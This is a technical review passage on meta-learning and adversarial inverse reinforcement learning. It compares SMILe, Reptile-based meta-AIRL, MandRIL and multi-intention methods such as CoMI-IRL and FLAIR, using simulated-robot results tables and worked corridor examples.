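The discriminator D(s,a,C) is an ordinary classifier. Unlike AIRL's, it does not take the policy's action probability as an input and has no f inside it. The policy still maximises log D − log(1−D), and for the best possible discriminator this score equals

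log ρ_E(s,a|C) − log ρ_π(s,a|C)

The score is positive where the expert spends more time than the policy and negative where the expert spends less. Its average over the policy's own runs equals minus the KL divergence above, so improving the policy on this score brings the two distributions closer together. The paper was published at NeurIPS 2019, where a reviewer summed up the method as "AIRL with conditioning".

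Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick several training tasks, and for each one pick some of its demonstrations as the context.
2. Run the policy with that context in the task's environment, and add the run to a *replay buffer*, a store of past runs, for that task.
3. Train the discriminator to separate the task's expert steps from the steps in its buffer. Both kinds of step come with the context.
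4. Improve the policy on the discriminator's scores for stored steps, using an algorithm called soft actor-critic that can learn from old runs.

An encoder condenses the demonstrations in the context into a vector for both networks, and it learns only in step 3. Ghasemipour and colleagues chose this because the discriminator receives both expert and policy steps, while the policy receives only a score. Using the context lowers the discriminator's error. For example, if the context shows an expert going right, a step to the left must come from the policy. The encoder can therefore become informative without an information term, in line with the PEMIRL reviewer's suggestion.

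The buffers save time because without them, AIRL needs fresh runs after each policy update, which is slow with dozens of tasks. But the discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of present and past policies. Reweighting the old steps would correct this exactly, but the weights are hard to estimate, and the researchers left them out with no visible harm. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, they described this reuse as a way to speed up training, not a core contribution.

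### What the grouped data provide

SMILe needs demonstrations grouped by task, although the groups don't need labels. PEMIRL and InfoGAIL don't need this grouping. The grouping lets SMILe pair a context from one demonstration with expert steps from another, so the encoder must capture what demonstrations of the same task have in common. With ungrouped data, the only steps certain to match a demonstration are its own. An encoder trained on those could succeed by encoding accidental details, such as a wobble in one run.

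A laboratory that records 16 demonstrations of each job has such groups already, but a collection of taxi trips usually does not.

### Results on simulated robots

The main baseline was Meta-BC, a conditioned form of *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It used the same encoder and policy networks as SMILe. A second baseline, Meta-DAgger, also queries an expert for the correct action in states that the learner itself visits. It therefore makes the much stronger assumption that an expert is available throughout training.

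In the first experiment, a Half-Cheetah had to hold a target speed. Training used speeds from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and testing used the speeds halfway between them. The Walker experiment kept the task fixed and varied the dynamics of a two-legged robot, with 50 settings for training and 25 for testing. On the Walker experiment's scale, 0 is the score of a policy trained on the unmodified robot, and 1 is the score of an expert trained on the setting being evaluated.

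| | Speed error, 4 thinned demonstrations per task | Speed error, 64 full demonstrations per task | Walker score | Ant classification, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta-BC** | 0.931 | 0.340 | −0.403 | 50% |
| **SMILe** | 0.181 | 0.118 | 0.710 | 68% |
| **SMILe, states only** | 0.186 | 0.138 | 0.738 | 65% |
| **Meta-DAgger** | – | 0.082 | 0.275 | 67% |

"Thinned" means the researchers kept only every 20th step. With four such demonstrations per task, cloning did worse than a robot that ignores the task and always runs at 1.5, which would have a mean error of 0.75. SMILe's error was about a fifth of cloning's. Meta-DAgger had the lowest error, but it relied on many queries to the expert.

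On Walker, the ranking of SMILe and Meta-DAgger reversed. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that slightly wrong actions quickly make the robot fall, and that a policy trained to reach the expert's later states has to learn to stay upright.

The states-only variant replaces each state-action pair with a pair of successive states (s,s′), so it can learn from recordings that lack the expert's actions. It performed almost as well as the state-action version on all of these tests.

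In another test, an Ant had to walk to a target point on a circle after one demonstration. Training used 32 targets, and testing used 16 new ones halfway between neighbouring training targets. Both SMILe variants came close to most of the new targets, and Meta-DAgger performed about as well, while Meta-BC came close to few.

The classification task in the last column required the Ant to combine up to eight demonstrations. The Ant observed two points on opposite sides of a hidden boundary and had to walk to one of two places, depending on which side the first point was on. SMILe's 68% is well above chance, but it is hard to judge without knowing how a simple linear classifier would do with the same examples, as a reviewer asked.

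The reviewers also asked for tests on tasks outside the training range and a comparison with other meta-IRL methods. The published paper added a comparison with Meta-DAgger, but not with another meta-IRL method. The results are strong evidence that SMILe beats behavioral cloning, but they provide little evidence about whether it beats a method that learns a reward.

### Distribution matching or reward recovery?

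Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that matching the expert's state-action distribution ρ(s,a), not recovering its reward, defines maximum-entropy IRL. Behavioral cloning trains only on states that the expert visited, so a small error takes the policy to a state outside the data, where it makes larger errors and drifts further. Matching ρ(s,a) avoids this drift because the policy must also spend its time in the same states as the expert.

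Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) tested this explanation in a companion paper, *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*. AIRL differs from cloning in two ways. It matches the distribution of states, and it minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises behaviour the expert never shows more heavily than gaps in coverage. They built FAIRL, a version of AIRL that uses cloning's direction but still matches states. With four demonstrations on the Ant, cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. The direction of the divergence therefore cannot explain AIRL's advantage, which leaves state matching as the likely cause. But the experiment did not test a reward term separated from shaping, and it never changed the environment.

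Fu and colleagues take the opposing view, calling the discriminator in GAIL "unsuitable as a reward" because it outputs ½ for every step once the policy matches the expert. The same reasoning applies to SMILe, whose score then becomes log 1 = 0 everywhere. AIRL avoids this because its reward is in f, which stays informative even when D is ½. However, SMILe's buffers keep old runs among the negative examples, so its final score may still favour the expert's steps. The score would then measure the contrast with earlier policies' mistakes, which depend on how training went.

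The two views predict different behaviour when the robot can do something the expert could not. Suppose the corridor robot gets stronger motors and can jump from cell 0 straight to cell 3. A policy that matches the old five-step demonstration still walks through cells 1 and 2 and spends two steps at the goal. A policy trained on the reward for cell 3 jumps at once and spends four steps there. If a new wall blocks the expert's route, as in Fu and colleagues' maze, matching becomes impossible, but the reward still favours a detour. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, notes more generally that an imitator with different dynamics may be unable to reproduce the expert's transitions.

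State matching can still work after some changes of dynamics. If a technician swaps the robot's motor wires, the robot can still follow the recorded sequence of cells. The states-only variant could train again in the new environment against the old recordings and learn which button now moves the robot right. A change of dynamics therefore requires a separated reward only when the best *states* change or the old demonstrations are no longer available for training.

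On the matching view, a separate reward term should bring no benefit if the environment stays the same after the demonstration, and Fu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. GAIL scored 1,359 on the Ant and AIRL scored 1,239, while AIRL did better on the Half-Cheetah, and they call the overall difference negligible. The evidence favors the reward view when the environment does change. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the output of an InfoGAIL-style discriminator failed as a reward for training new policies.

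SMILe's success on Walker is not a counterexample, because the context demonstration came from an expert in the new dynamics. It already showed a gait that worked, so the policy only had to match it. Yu and colleagues recorded the demonstration before changing the environment, so their learner had to find a new way to reach the goal.

A good reward can also be hard to learn from. In the circle task, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 near the target and 0 elsewhere, and told the policy where the target was. The policy still failed to learn the task, apparently because it rarely came across the reward by chance. A new policy trained on a recovered reward this sparse would have the same problem, whereas a demonstration would show it how to reach the target.

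### Methods that combine the two

Matching and reward recovery are compatible. *f-IRL* (2020) describes a method that matches the expert's state distribution and also returns a fixed reward function. It also argues, against part of the matching account, that AIRL does not minimise this kind of KL divergence between distributions over states alone. Pure matching is still used, as in *PDM* (2026), which applies a two-sided form of it to legged robots and includes the discriminator's output in the training reward.

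The most informative recent comparison is in *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026), which tested combinations of dynamics and goal that the learner had encountered only separately. For each new combination, the learner received 20% of the states from one expert run. On four simulated robots, with the expert's score set to 1, a method that matches the expert's behaviour without an explicit reward scored about 0.9. An earlier method for transferable rewards scored only 0.50 to 0.57, because it did not separate the goal from the dynamics. ConTraIRL, which represents the two separately and builds its reward from both, scored 0.93 to 0.97.

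An explicit reward did worse than matching when it combined the two factors, and slightly better when it separated them. ConTraIRL also had labels for the goal, the dynamics and the stage of the task. It trained its target policies alongside the reward, so it did not test whether a finished reward works later in an unfamiliar environment. When Gui and colleagues withheld the expert states from the new combination on the Half-Cheetah, every method scored 0.06 or less.

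## Can a reward network be trained to adapt in a few gradient steps?

PEMIRL and SMILe adapt to a new task by changing an input to their networks, whose weights stay fixed after meta-training. The alternative is to update the weights, starting from a reward network trained on earlier tasks and training it a little further on the new demonstrations. This works well in small, known environments where the learner can compute the maximum-entropy policy exactly. There is much less evidence that it works for adversarial IRL, partly because the already trained reward network still needs a policy to train against.

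### Learning a starting point

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in a paper of the same name, looks for initial weights φ that give a low loss on a new task after one or a few gradient steps on a little data. Its gradient must account for how those steps depend on φ, so it needs second derivatives. Reptile, a cheaper method that Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) presented in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, avoids them by repeating three steps:

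1. Pick a training task and copy φ into θ₀.
2. Train on that task for N ordinary gradient steps, ending at θ_N.
3. Move the starting point part of the way there: φ ← φ + α(θ_N − φ).

Suppose the corridor robot's reward has two weights, one for energy use, which every expert dislikes equally, and one for the cell number. The best weights are (−2, 1) when the goal is on the right and (−2, −1) when it is on the left, and N steps are enough to reach them. Starting from (0, 0) with α = 0.5, a right-hand task moves φ to (−1, 0.5), and a left-hand task then moves it to (−1.5, −0.25). With more tasks and a smaller α, φ settles near (−2, 0). The energy weight is already correct there, so a new demonstration only has to show whether the goal is on the right or the left.

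In this example, fitting a reward to the pooled demonstrations would give much the same result. With one inner step (N = 1), Reptile is gradient descent on the pooled loss. Nichol and colleagues show, using an approximation for small steps, that taking more inner steps adds a second term to the average update. This term makes gradients from different batches of the same task agree more, so a step on one demonstration also improves the fit to others from that task. Its weight relative to the pooled term is ½(N−1)η, where η is the inner step size. For MAML, the relative weight is four times as large.

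The second part matters in neural networks because many settings of the weights give the same output, but some are easier to retrain than others. Nichol and colleagues show this with sine waves of random height and phase. The waves average to zero, so a network trained on all of them together just learns to output zero. A network trained with Reptile also starts with outputs close to zero, but after 32 gradient steps on ten points from a new wave, it closely fits the whole curve. The corridor's two goals also cancel when averaged, but a well-prepared reward network could still adapt quickly to either one.

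### Pulling each task towards the average

Gleave and Habryka first tried something simpler than meta-learning. They gave each labelled task its own reward weights θᵢ and maximised

log-likelihood of task i's demonstrations − ½λ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ is the current average of the weights over all tasks. The penalty acts as a Gaussian prior centred on θ̄, and a larger λ makes the prior tighter.

This method, which uses no discriminator, needed only two target demonstrations on the 9 × 9 grid with gold and silver. The grid also contained walls, dirt, grass and lava, and one move in five slipped sideways. The learner had no information about what each cell contained, so it had to learn a separate reward for every cell. All three tasks gave the same rewards for dirt, grass and lava, so the average could supply these, and the target demonstrations only had to determine the values of gold and silver.

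Two demonstrations were enough in all five runs. Single-task IRL needed at least 50 even in its best run, and several of its runs still had negative total reward after 100 demonstrations. The average alone was not enough, because every method failed on the gold-only and silver-only tasks without a demonstration of the target.

The strength of the penalty mattered when there were few demonstrations. Of the three values tested, λ = 0.1 gave the best and most consistent results, while results for 0.01 and 1 varied widely between runs. All three did well by 20 demonstrations. Gleave and Habryka used the best value from this sweep for their main comparison, so the figure of two demonstrations is probably somewhat optimistic.

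They decided against applying the same penalty to neural networks, because the distance between two networks' weights is a poor measure of how much their rewards differ. A small change to one weight can alter the reward far more than a large change to another. Later work suggests that a penalty on weights can still be useful in continuous control if its centre, θ̄, is learned. Liu and Zhu (2024, *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) chose θ̄ so that weights fitted to one trajectory, with a penalty for moving away from θ̄, would also explain other trajectories from the same task. They learned θ̄ from 50 tasks in which a Half-Cheetah ran at speeds between 0 and 3, then gave the learner one expert run at a new speed between 1.5 and 2. The learned policy's average return was −215 with the penalty and −387 without it, compared with −182 for the expert. The penalty also helped on two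 other simulated robots. This method, too, fits the reward by maximum likelihood and has no discriminator.

### MAML with an exact planner

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) applied MAML directly to maximum-entropy IRL in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, MandRIL, is the non-adversarial counterpart of the meta-AIRL methods below. It splits each training task's demonstrations into two sets and then:

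1. computes how often the maximum-entropy policy for the current reward would visit each state;
2. compares these frequencies with the first set of demonstrations and takes a gradient step, which gives adapted weights;
3. repeats the calculation with the adapted reward and compares the result with the second set;
4. traces the remaining error back through the gradient step and updates the starting point.

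The fourth step takes the most computation. Changing the reward changes the policy and therefore the visit frequencies, so the method needs the derivative of those frequencies with respect to the reward. Dynamic programming can compute this derivative, but only if the set of states is finite and the dynamics are known. However, the method does not require training a separate policy network.

Learning a starting point φ is closely related to Gleave and Habryka's penalty. A few gradient steps can't move the weights far from φ, so stopping early also acts as a prior centred on φ. For a linear model with a quadratic loss, early stopping gives exactly the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior. Xu and colleagues call this a coarse approximation for deep networks.

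Xu and colleagues first tested MandRIL on a top-down navigation game in which the agent had to reach one object, avoid two others and walk on dirt rather than grass. The reward network had to learn all this from pixels. After meta-training it on 1,000 tasks, they adapted it to a new task using demonstrations from one layout, then evaluated the adapted reward with the same objects rearranged. MandRIL clearly beat training from scratch with fewer than ten demonstrations, but training from scratch caught up at around 20.

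The second test used first-person views in simulated houses. The agent had to either walk to a target or pick up an object and carry it somewhere. The learner had 1,004 training tasks and five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows success rates for new tasks in houses from training.

| | Pick up and carry | Navigate |
|---|---|---|
| **MandRIL** | 52.3% | 90.7% |
| **Maximum-entropy IRL from scratch** | 42.4% | 87.9% |
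| **Pooled pretraining, then fine-tuning** | 37.3% | 83.7% |
| **MandRIL before adaptation** | 6.0% | 35.3% |
| **Behavioural cloning** | 0.4% | 8.2% |

Pooled pretraining used the same earlier tasks as MandRIL but did worse than starting from random weights. MandRIL's benefit therefore came from training the network to adapt, not just from more data. Its starting point was a poor reward, so most of the final reward's quality came from the few gradient steps on the new task. The gain over training from scratch was substantial only on the harder task.

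Xu and colleagues also report an overall success rate of 77.3% for MandRIL, against 65.4% for training from scratch and 20.7% before adaptation. The 77.3% is hard to reconcile with the two rates in the table. Each of the other methods' overall rates is close to an equally weighted average of its rates on the two kinds of task, and the same average for MandRIL would be about 72%. MandRIL would still be the best method, but by a smaller margin.

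In the navigation game, performance on new tasks kept improving for up to 20 gradient steps, although meta-training used one or three inner steps.

### Finding a policy for the reward to train against

Exact planning isn't possible in continuous robotics tasks with unknown dynamics, so Gleave and Habryka used AIRL as the inner loop of Reptile. Their method, *meta-AIRL*, picks a task, runs N steps of AIRL from the current initial reward weights, and moves the initial weights towards the result. AIRL trains a reward and a policy together, but this procedure learns initial weights only for the reward, so they tried two ways to supply the policy.

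- **A random policy for each task.** The policy starts afresh whenever the learner picks a task. This suits the corridor, where random moves soon visit every cell. A legged robot with a random policy would mostly fall over, so the discriminator would learn little about good and bad ways to walk.
- **A stored policy for each task.** Training resumes from the policy that the task had last time. By then, other tasks have changed the reward, and the stored policy may be far from optimal for it. Gleave and Habryka therefore suggest working through small groups of tasks, so that each one comes round often.

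They tested both on a version of mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. Their version had a goal flag on one hill and a decoy flag on the other, with a reward of 100 points for reaching the goal and -100 for touching the decoy.

In the first test, the goal was always on the left in one task and always on the right in the other. Meta-AIRL found near-optimal policies, but so did ordinary AIRL from a handful of demonstrations, which left little for meta-learning to improve. In the second test, the goal was the blue flag in one task and the red flag in the other, and the flags swapped sides at random between episodes. Ordinary AIRL could not reliably solve even one of these tasks with 100 demonstrations. Meta-AIRL also failed, as one would expect, because Reptile can only learn a good starting point if the underlying AIRL training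 makes progress.

Gleave and Habryka base their conjecture about mode collapse on this test, because successful runs could go up either hill. The problem differs from averaging over unlabelled goals because the state included the positions of both flags, which gave a single policy enough information to choose the correct hill in every episode. If the conjecture is right, adding a task variable would not fix the problem. However, they tested the idea on only one small problem and did not try the remedies they proposed from research on generative networks.

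They also found that training a new policy on AIRL's learned reward failed from most random starting points, even when AIRL's own policy did well. They concluded that the reward often overfits to the policy trained alongside it. This is a serious problem for meta-learning only the reward, since the reward is meant for training new policies. They suggested meta-learning both the reward and policy networks, but expected this to require significant advances in meta-reinforcement learning.

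### Learning to change lanes

Wang, Li and Chan (2021) took up that approach in *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*. Their method, also called Meta-AIRL, learns a starting point for both the discriminator and the policy. A new task begins with a policy that can already drive, so there is no need to choose between a random policy and a stored one.

For each training task, the method copies both networks and trains them with AIRL. It makes 50 discriminator updates for every policy update, because the policy gets its reward from the discriminator and benefits from a good one early on. Reptile then moves the discriminator's starting point half of the way towards the average of its trained copies, and the policy's starting point a quarter of the way. Wang and colleagues found that the slower policy update made training more stable.

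The learner had to decide when a simulated car should change lanes and which gap it should enter. The state consisted of 44 numbers, including the positions, speeds and accelerations of the car and its neighbours. The training tasks were two driving styles, conservative and neutral, with 3,000 simulated expert demonstrations each. After 2,500 rounds of meta-training, the learner received 5 to 50 demonstrations of an aggressive style and made 10 updates. If each update kept the 50-to-1 ratio of discriminator to policy updates, the learner made 500 discriminator updates and 10 policy updates in total.

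Wang and colleagues compared Meta-AIRL with AIRL trained from scratch and with a model pretrained on both styles, then fine-tuned on the new one. Meta-AIRL already performed well with about 10 demonstrations. It had higher success rates than the other two methods and came closest to the expert's driving style. The table shows how far each method's distribution of driving measurements was from the expert's, so lower is better.

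| | Meta-AIRL | Pretraining and fine-tuning | AIRL from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum acceleration** | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| **Maximum speed** | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| **Minimum acceleration** | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| **Minimum speed** | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

These measurements are more informative than the study's total rewards, which come from the learned discriminator rather than an independent measure of good driving.

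The results also count against the strongest form of Gleave and Habryka's conjecture. The expert drivers sometimes waited for a gap, sometimes overtook to reach one, and sometimes gave up the manoeuvre, yet AIRL learned to change lanes successfully in nearly every episode. It can therefore handle at least some varied behaviour. However, the two settings differ in many other ways. For example, the lane-change policy chooses among a few discrete actions.

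Two training tasks and one test task can't show much about adaptation in general. Conservative, neutral and aggressive driving lie roughly along one line, so the method may only have learned to continue in the direction set by the first two styles. A style that differed in another way, such as leaving early but slowly, would be a better test. For a related method that also learns constraints, Liu and Zhu (2024) prove in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the error on a new task can be small if the task is close to the training tasks, but it is hard to judge from two styles how close the third one is.

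More training tasks might have helped. *Generalize and Guide*, which proposes a different few-shot method, reports that success at block stacking improved as the number of related tasks rose from two to four, then stayed about level up to eight. For lever pulling, adding tasks made almost no difference.

The study also doesn't establish that the *reward* adapts well. Both networks started from learned weights, and Wang and colleagues evaluated the policy trained alongside the reward, so a good starting policy could account for much of the gain. Training a new policy from scratch on the adapted reward would test this, and Gleave and Habryka's method usually failed that test.

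### Changing the weights or changing an input

The table compares these methods with PEMIRL, which infers a latent variable instead of retraining the reward.

| | Needs training demonstrations sorted by task | How it gets a reward for a new task | Separate shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gleave and Habryka, penalty** | Yes | Fits new weights near the average | No |
| **Xu and colleagues** | Yes | Up to 20 gradient steps, each with exact planning | No |
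| **Wang and colleagues** | Yes | 10 rounds of AIRL, which also train the policy | No |
| **PEMIRL** | No | One pass through the inference network | Yes |

Methods that learn initial weights need demonstrations sorted by task because each inner training run must use data from a single task. A mixed batch would pull the weights towards a reward pooled across tasks. PEMIRL has no inner training runs, so it doesn't need the demonstrations sorted for this purpose.

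Gradient adaptation has an advantage when the new task is unlike the earlier ones. Changing m can only select among rewards that PEMIRL's network already represents, while gradient steps can keep changing the network as more demonstrations arrive, and in the limit they amount to ordinary IRL. Xu and colleagues found some support for this when they tested two networks that took the demonstrations as an input and did not retrain. Both fitted the layouts in the demonstrations but did poorly when the objects moved. These were simple baselines without PEMIRL's information term, however, so the result is weak evidence about PEMIRL itself. *Generalize and Guide*, one of the most recent comparisons, has nine baselines, including PEMIRL, but none of them learns a starting point for the reward.

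The missing shaping term matters most for Wang and colleagues. Their f(s,a) can depend on the action in any way, so even with ideal training it would only capture which gap an aggressive driver chooses, without separating out what the driver wants. This is enough to imitate the driver on the same road, but there is no reason to expect good behaviour from a car that brakes or accelerates differently. Xu and colleagues evaluated their adapted rewards in new layouts, but kept the rules of movement the same.

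Reptile could be used with AIRL's two-part reward. One could learn starting weights for r and h separately, adapt both to the new task, and then discard h before training a policy in another environment.

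## How are several intentions told apart, between demonstrators and within one demonstration?

When demonstrations aren't sorted by task, the learner has to sort them itself. This is easiest when each demonstration has a single intention and different intentions lead to clearly different behaviour. It is harder when people pursue the same goal in different styles, because splitting their demonstrations by style leaves less data for learning the shared goal. It is harder still when the intention changes partway through a demonstration, because the learner must also find when it changes. Researchers have extended AIRL to all of these cases, but they have mostly shown that the resulting policies are better and have tested the learned rewards much less.

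### Sorting demonstrations by the reward that explains them

Sorting by intention looks circular. To infer a reward, the learner needs to know which demonstrations share it, and to find those demonstrations, it needs the reward. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) starts from a rough guess and alternates between the two problems. Babes and colleagues applied it to IRL in 2011, with the number of rewards fixed in advance. Their method repeats two steps:

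1. In the E-step, calculate the probability that each reward produced each demonstration. This depends on how probable the recorded actions are under the policy for that reward.
2. In the M-step, update each reward by IRL, weighting every demonstration by its probability from the E-step.

Suppose the corridor's experts head for cell 3 or cell −3 equally often, and the learner starts with two slightly different rewards, A and B. The policy for A steps right with probability 0.4 and takes each of the other actions with probability 0.3. The policy for B favours left by the same margin. Three steps to the right have probability 0.064 under A and 0.027 under B, so the E-step gives A 70% of the weight for a right-going demonstration. The M-step then makes A favour the right more strongly, which raises A's share in the next E-step. After several rounds, A fits the right-going demonstrations and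 B fits the left-going ones.

The small initial difference between A and B is essential. If they started out identical, every demonstration would count equally towards both, so they would receive the same updates and end up as two copies of the pooled reward.

### When the number of intentions is unknown

*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the number of rewards grow with the data. It uses a Dirichlet-process prior, a probability distribution over groupings that always leaves room for another group. Let n_k be the number of other demonstrations that currently have intention k. The probabilities for a demonstration τ are then

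P(existing intention k | τ) ∝ n_k · ∏ π_k(a|s)

P(new intention | τ) ∝ α · ∏ π_new(a|s)

The products run over the steps of the demonstration, and the constant α controls how readily the method creates new intentions. The policy π_new belongs to a freshly initialised reward.

In a corridor with six right-going demonstrations, four left-going ones and α = 1, suppose the two existing policies take their preferred action with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1, while a new policy takes each action with probability ⅓. An eleventh expert steps right once and stays in cell 1 for four steps. The right-going intention gets a weight of 6 × 0.8 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00048, the left-going one gets 0.00004, and a new intention gets (⅓)⁵ = 0.0041. Normalizing these weights gives the new intention a probability of 89%. If the expert had walked to cell 3 and stayed there, the right-going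 intention would have had a probability of 99.8%.

Exact EM becomes intractable when the number of intentions is unbounded, so the paper proposes two approximations. One samples a single intention for each demonstration from the probabilities above and deletes any intention left without demonstrations. The other draws a candidate intention from the prior and compares only that candidate with the current intention. It always accepts a candidate that explains the demonstration better, and sometimes accepts one that doesn't.

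All demonstrations train the reward network's shared layers, so the network does not have to learn every feature useful for a rare intention from that intention's few examples alone.

The method requires users to choose α instead of the number of intentions, but α still influences how many intentions it finds. For 100 demonstrations, the expected number under the prior is about 5 if α = 1 and about 16 if α = 5. This influence is weaker when demonstrations are long, because they provide more evidence. A more serious limit for robotics is that the method requires known dynamics and has to solve for the policy of every reward, including each proposed new one.

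### Sorting by behaviour first

Mone and colleagues avoid the circular problem by grouping the demonstrations before they infer any reward. Their method, CoMI-IRL, trains a network to encode each trajectory as a vector. Training pulls together two slightly perturbed encodings of the same trajectory and pushes apart the encodings of different trajectories. The method then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours and finds tightly connected groups, without needing the number of groups in advance. Finally, it runs ordinary AIRL or GAIL on each group.

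They compared it with Ess-InfoGAIL, a 2023 successor to InfoGAIL that needs the number of intentions in advance and labels for a few demonstrations. The table shows how well each method's groups matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The true number of intentions was six for Reacher and Pusher and three for the other robots.

| | Reacher | Pusher | Walker | Hopper | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
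| **CoMI-IRL** | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Ess-InfoGAIL, correct number** | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| **Ess-InfoGAIL, told 12** | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Setting the wrong number of intentions clearly harms Ess-InfoGAIL, because it has to use every code it receives. Some of these sorting problems were easy, however, since simple K-means clustering of the raw trajectories also sorted Pusher and Hopper perfectly when given the correct number of intentions.

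Unlike most work in this area, the study also compared the learned rewards with the true ones, using the EPIC distance. This ranges from 0 (equivalent rewards) to 1 and ignores differences due to shaping and scale. On Hopper, the distance was 0.70 for Ess-InfoGAIL given the correct number of intentions, 0.72 for CoMI-IRL with GAIL, and 0.56 for CoMI-IRL with AIRL. Ess-InfoGAIL and CoMI-IRL had both sorted these demonstrations perfectly, so the lower distance came from AIRL rather than from sorting by behaviour.

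Experts who share an intention can behave differently. If two experts head for cell 0 from opposite ends of the corridor, they move in opposite directions, but one reward explains both. A method that sorts by reward can group them together, while one that sorts by behaviour will probably separate them.

On Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its fingertip to a target, CoMI-IRL found twelve groups instead of six because it separated arms with the elbow up from arms with the elbow down. The split is useful for someone who wants to choose the elbow position, but the true reward depends only on the fingertip. Each group's AIRL reward also penalised the other elbow position, and its average distance from the true reward was 0.71. Taking the higher of the two rewards for each target reduced the distance to 0.54.

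### One goal, several personal styles

The Reacher rewards each mixed a shared goal with a personal style. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, separate the two during training. Their method, Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD), assumes that all the demonstrators do the same task nearly optimally but have different preferences about how to do it. Table tennis players all want to return the ball, for example, but some prefer topspin and others slice. The reward for style i is

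R_i = R_task + α_i · R_style,i

where α_i sets the weight of the style. MSRD trains a separate policy for each style and uses R_i as the reward signal f in that style's AIRL discriminator. It also adds a penalty on the size of the style part, so anything that all the styles reward is cheapest to store once, in R_task. If two styles need rewards of 5 and 3 in some state, the shared part settles somewhere between these values and the style parts make up the difference.

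R_task is trained on everyone's demonstrations, so it has more data than any single style provides. Differences between the styles also help show which parts of the behaviour are optional. But the method cannot distinguish the goal from a habit that everyone shares. If every player in the data stands far from the table, standing there can become part of the task reward. The 2020 formulation also has no separate potential h, so shaping can end up in either the task reward or the style rewards.

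MSRD needs a style label for every demonstration, and all the data must be available before training starts.

### Explaining a new person with earlier policies

Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay (2022), in *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, removed both requirements with a method called DMSRD. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, developed it into FLAIR. Both methods receive demonstrations one at a time and respond to each as follows:

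1. Try to reproduce the demonstration by blending existing policies. The blended action is a weighted average of the actions that the policies would take. The method tries random weights and keeps those whose run visits the most similar states.
2. If the match is close enough, store the weights and train no new policy.
3. Otherwise, train a new policy and style reward with AIRL on this demonstration. Keep whichever of the blend and the new policy matches better.
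4. Update the shared task reward, the style rewards and their policies.

Blending saves a lot of training, but the average of two good actions can be bad. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, the blended policy may hit it. The check in step 2 should catch this failure, because the resulting run would not resemble the demonstration.

The blends also help to train the style rewards. If a demonstration has a weight of 0.3 on topspin, the topspin reward should make it 0.3 times as probable as a pure topspin demonstration. Under the maximum-entropy model, its total topspin reward must then be about 1.2 lower than the pure demonstration's, since log 0.3 ≈ −1.2. This rule is a heuristic, because a weight for averaging actions is not a ratio of probabilities, but FLAIR's average task returns were 70% better with it than without it.

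Chen and colleagues tested FLAIR with ten demonstrations in each of three simulated control tasks. The table shows the true task reward each method's policies collected (higher is better).

| | Inverted Pendulum | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AIRL** | −172.7 | −7,418 | −30,637 |
| **MSRD** | −166.4 | −9,895 | −74,166 |
| **FLAIR** | −38.5 | −6,347 | −7,064 |

MSRD did worse than AIRL on two of the three tasks, so a shared task reward does not guarantee better policies. FLAIR did best on all three, but the states it visited were only slightly closer to the demonstrated ones, with a divergence on average 4% lower than AIRL's. A policy can do the task well without copying a person's style, and how well it copies style is hard to measure. In the DMSRD study, DMSRD had by far the best returns on Lunar Lander, and its policies gave the demonstrations the highest probability,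 but the states they visited differed more from the demonstrated ones than either baseline's did.

FLAIR's learned task reward correlated with the true reward at 0.95 on Inverted Pendulum, 0.61 on Lunar Lander and 0.58 on Bipedal Walker. These correlations come from runs in the original environments, so they do not show that the reward would train a good policy in other environments.

Blending needed 77% fewer episodes than AIRL to match a demonstration equally well. FLAIR also kept performing well over a sequence of 100 demonstrations, creating 17 policies on Inverted Pendulum and 10 and 6 on the other two tasks. This test suited the method, because 95 of the demonstrations were blends of five original policies. Even so, FLAIR created more than three times as many policies as necessary on Inverted Pendulum.

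The most realistic test used a robot arm that played table tennis. One person taught it four strokes by moving the arm, and 28 other people then demonstrated their preferred stroke. They rated different policies, which the robot performed in random order. FLAIR's best blend scored 66.9 for doing the task and 96.6 for matching the person's style, compared with 56.6 and 90.0 for a policy trained from scratch.

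When FLAIR represents a person with a blend, it produces a policy for them but no style reward. If the environment changes, the shared task reward may still be useful, but FLAIR has no reward specific to that person for relearning their style.

### When the intention changes midway

Now suppose the corridor robot starts in cell 0, walks left to collect a parcel from cell −3, and then walks right to deliver it to cell 3. The demonstration contains one step left and one step right from each of cells 0, −1 and −2. If the state does not record whether the robot has the parcel, a policy that depends only on the cell will go each way half the time in those three cells. Sorting whole demonstrations by intention cannot help, because every demonstration contains both intentions.

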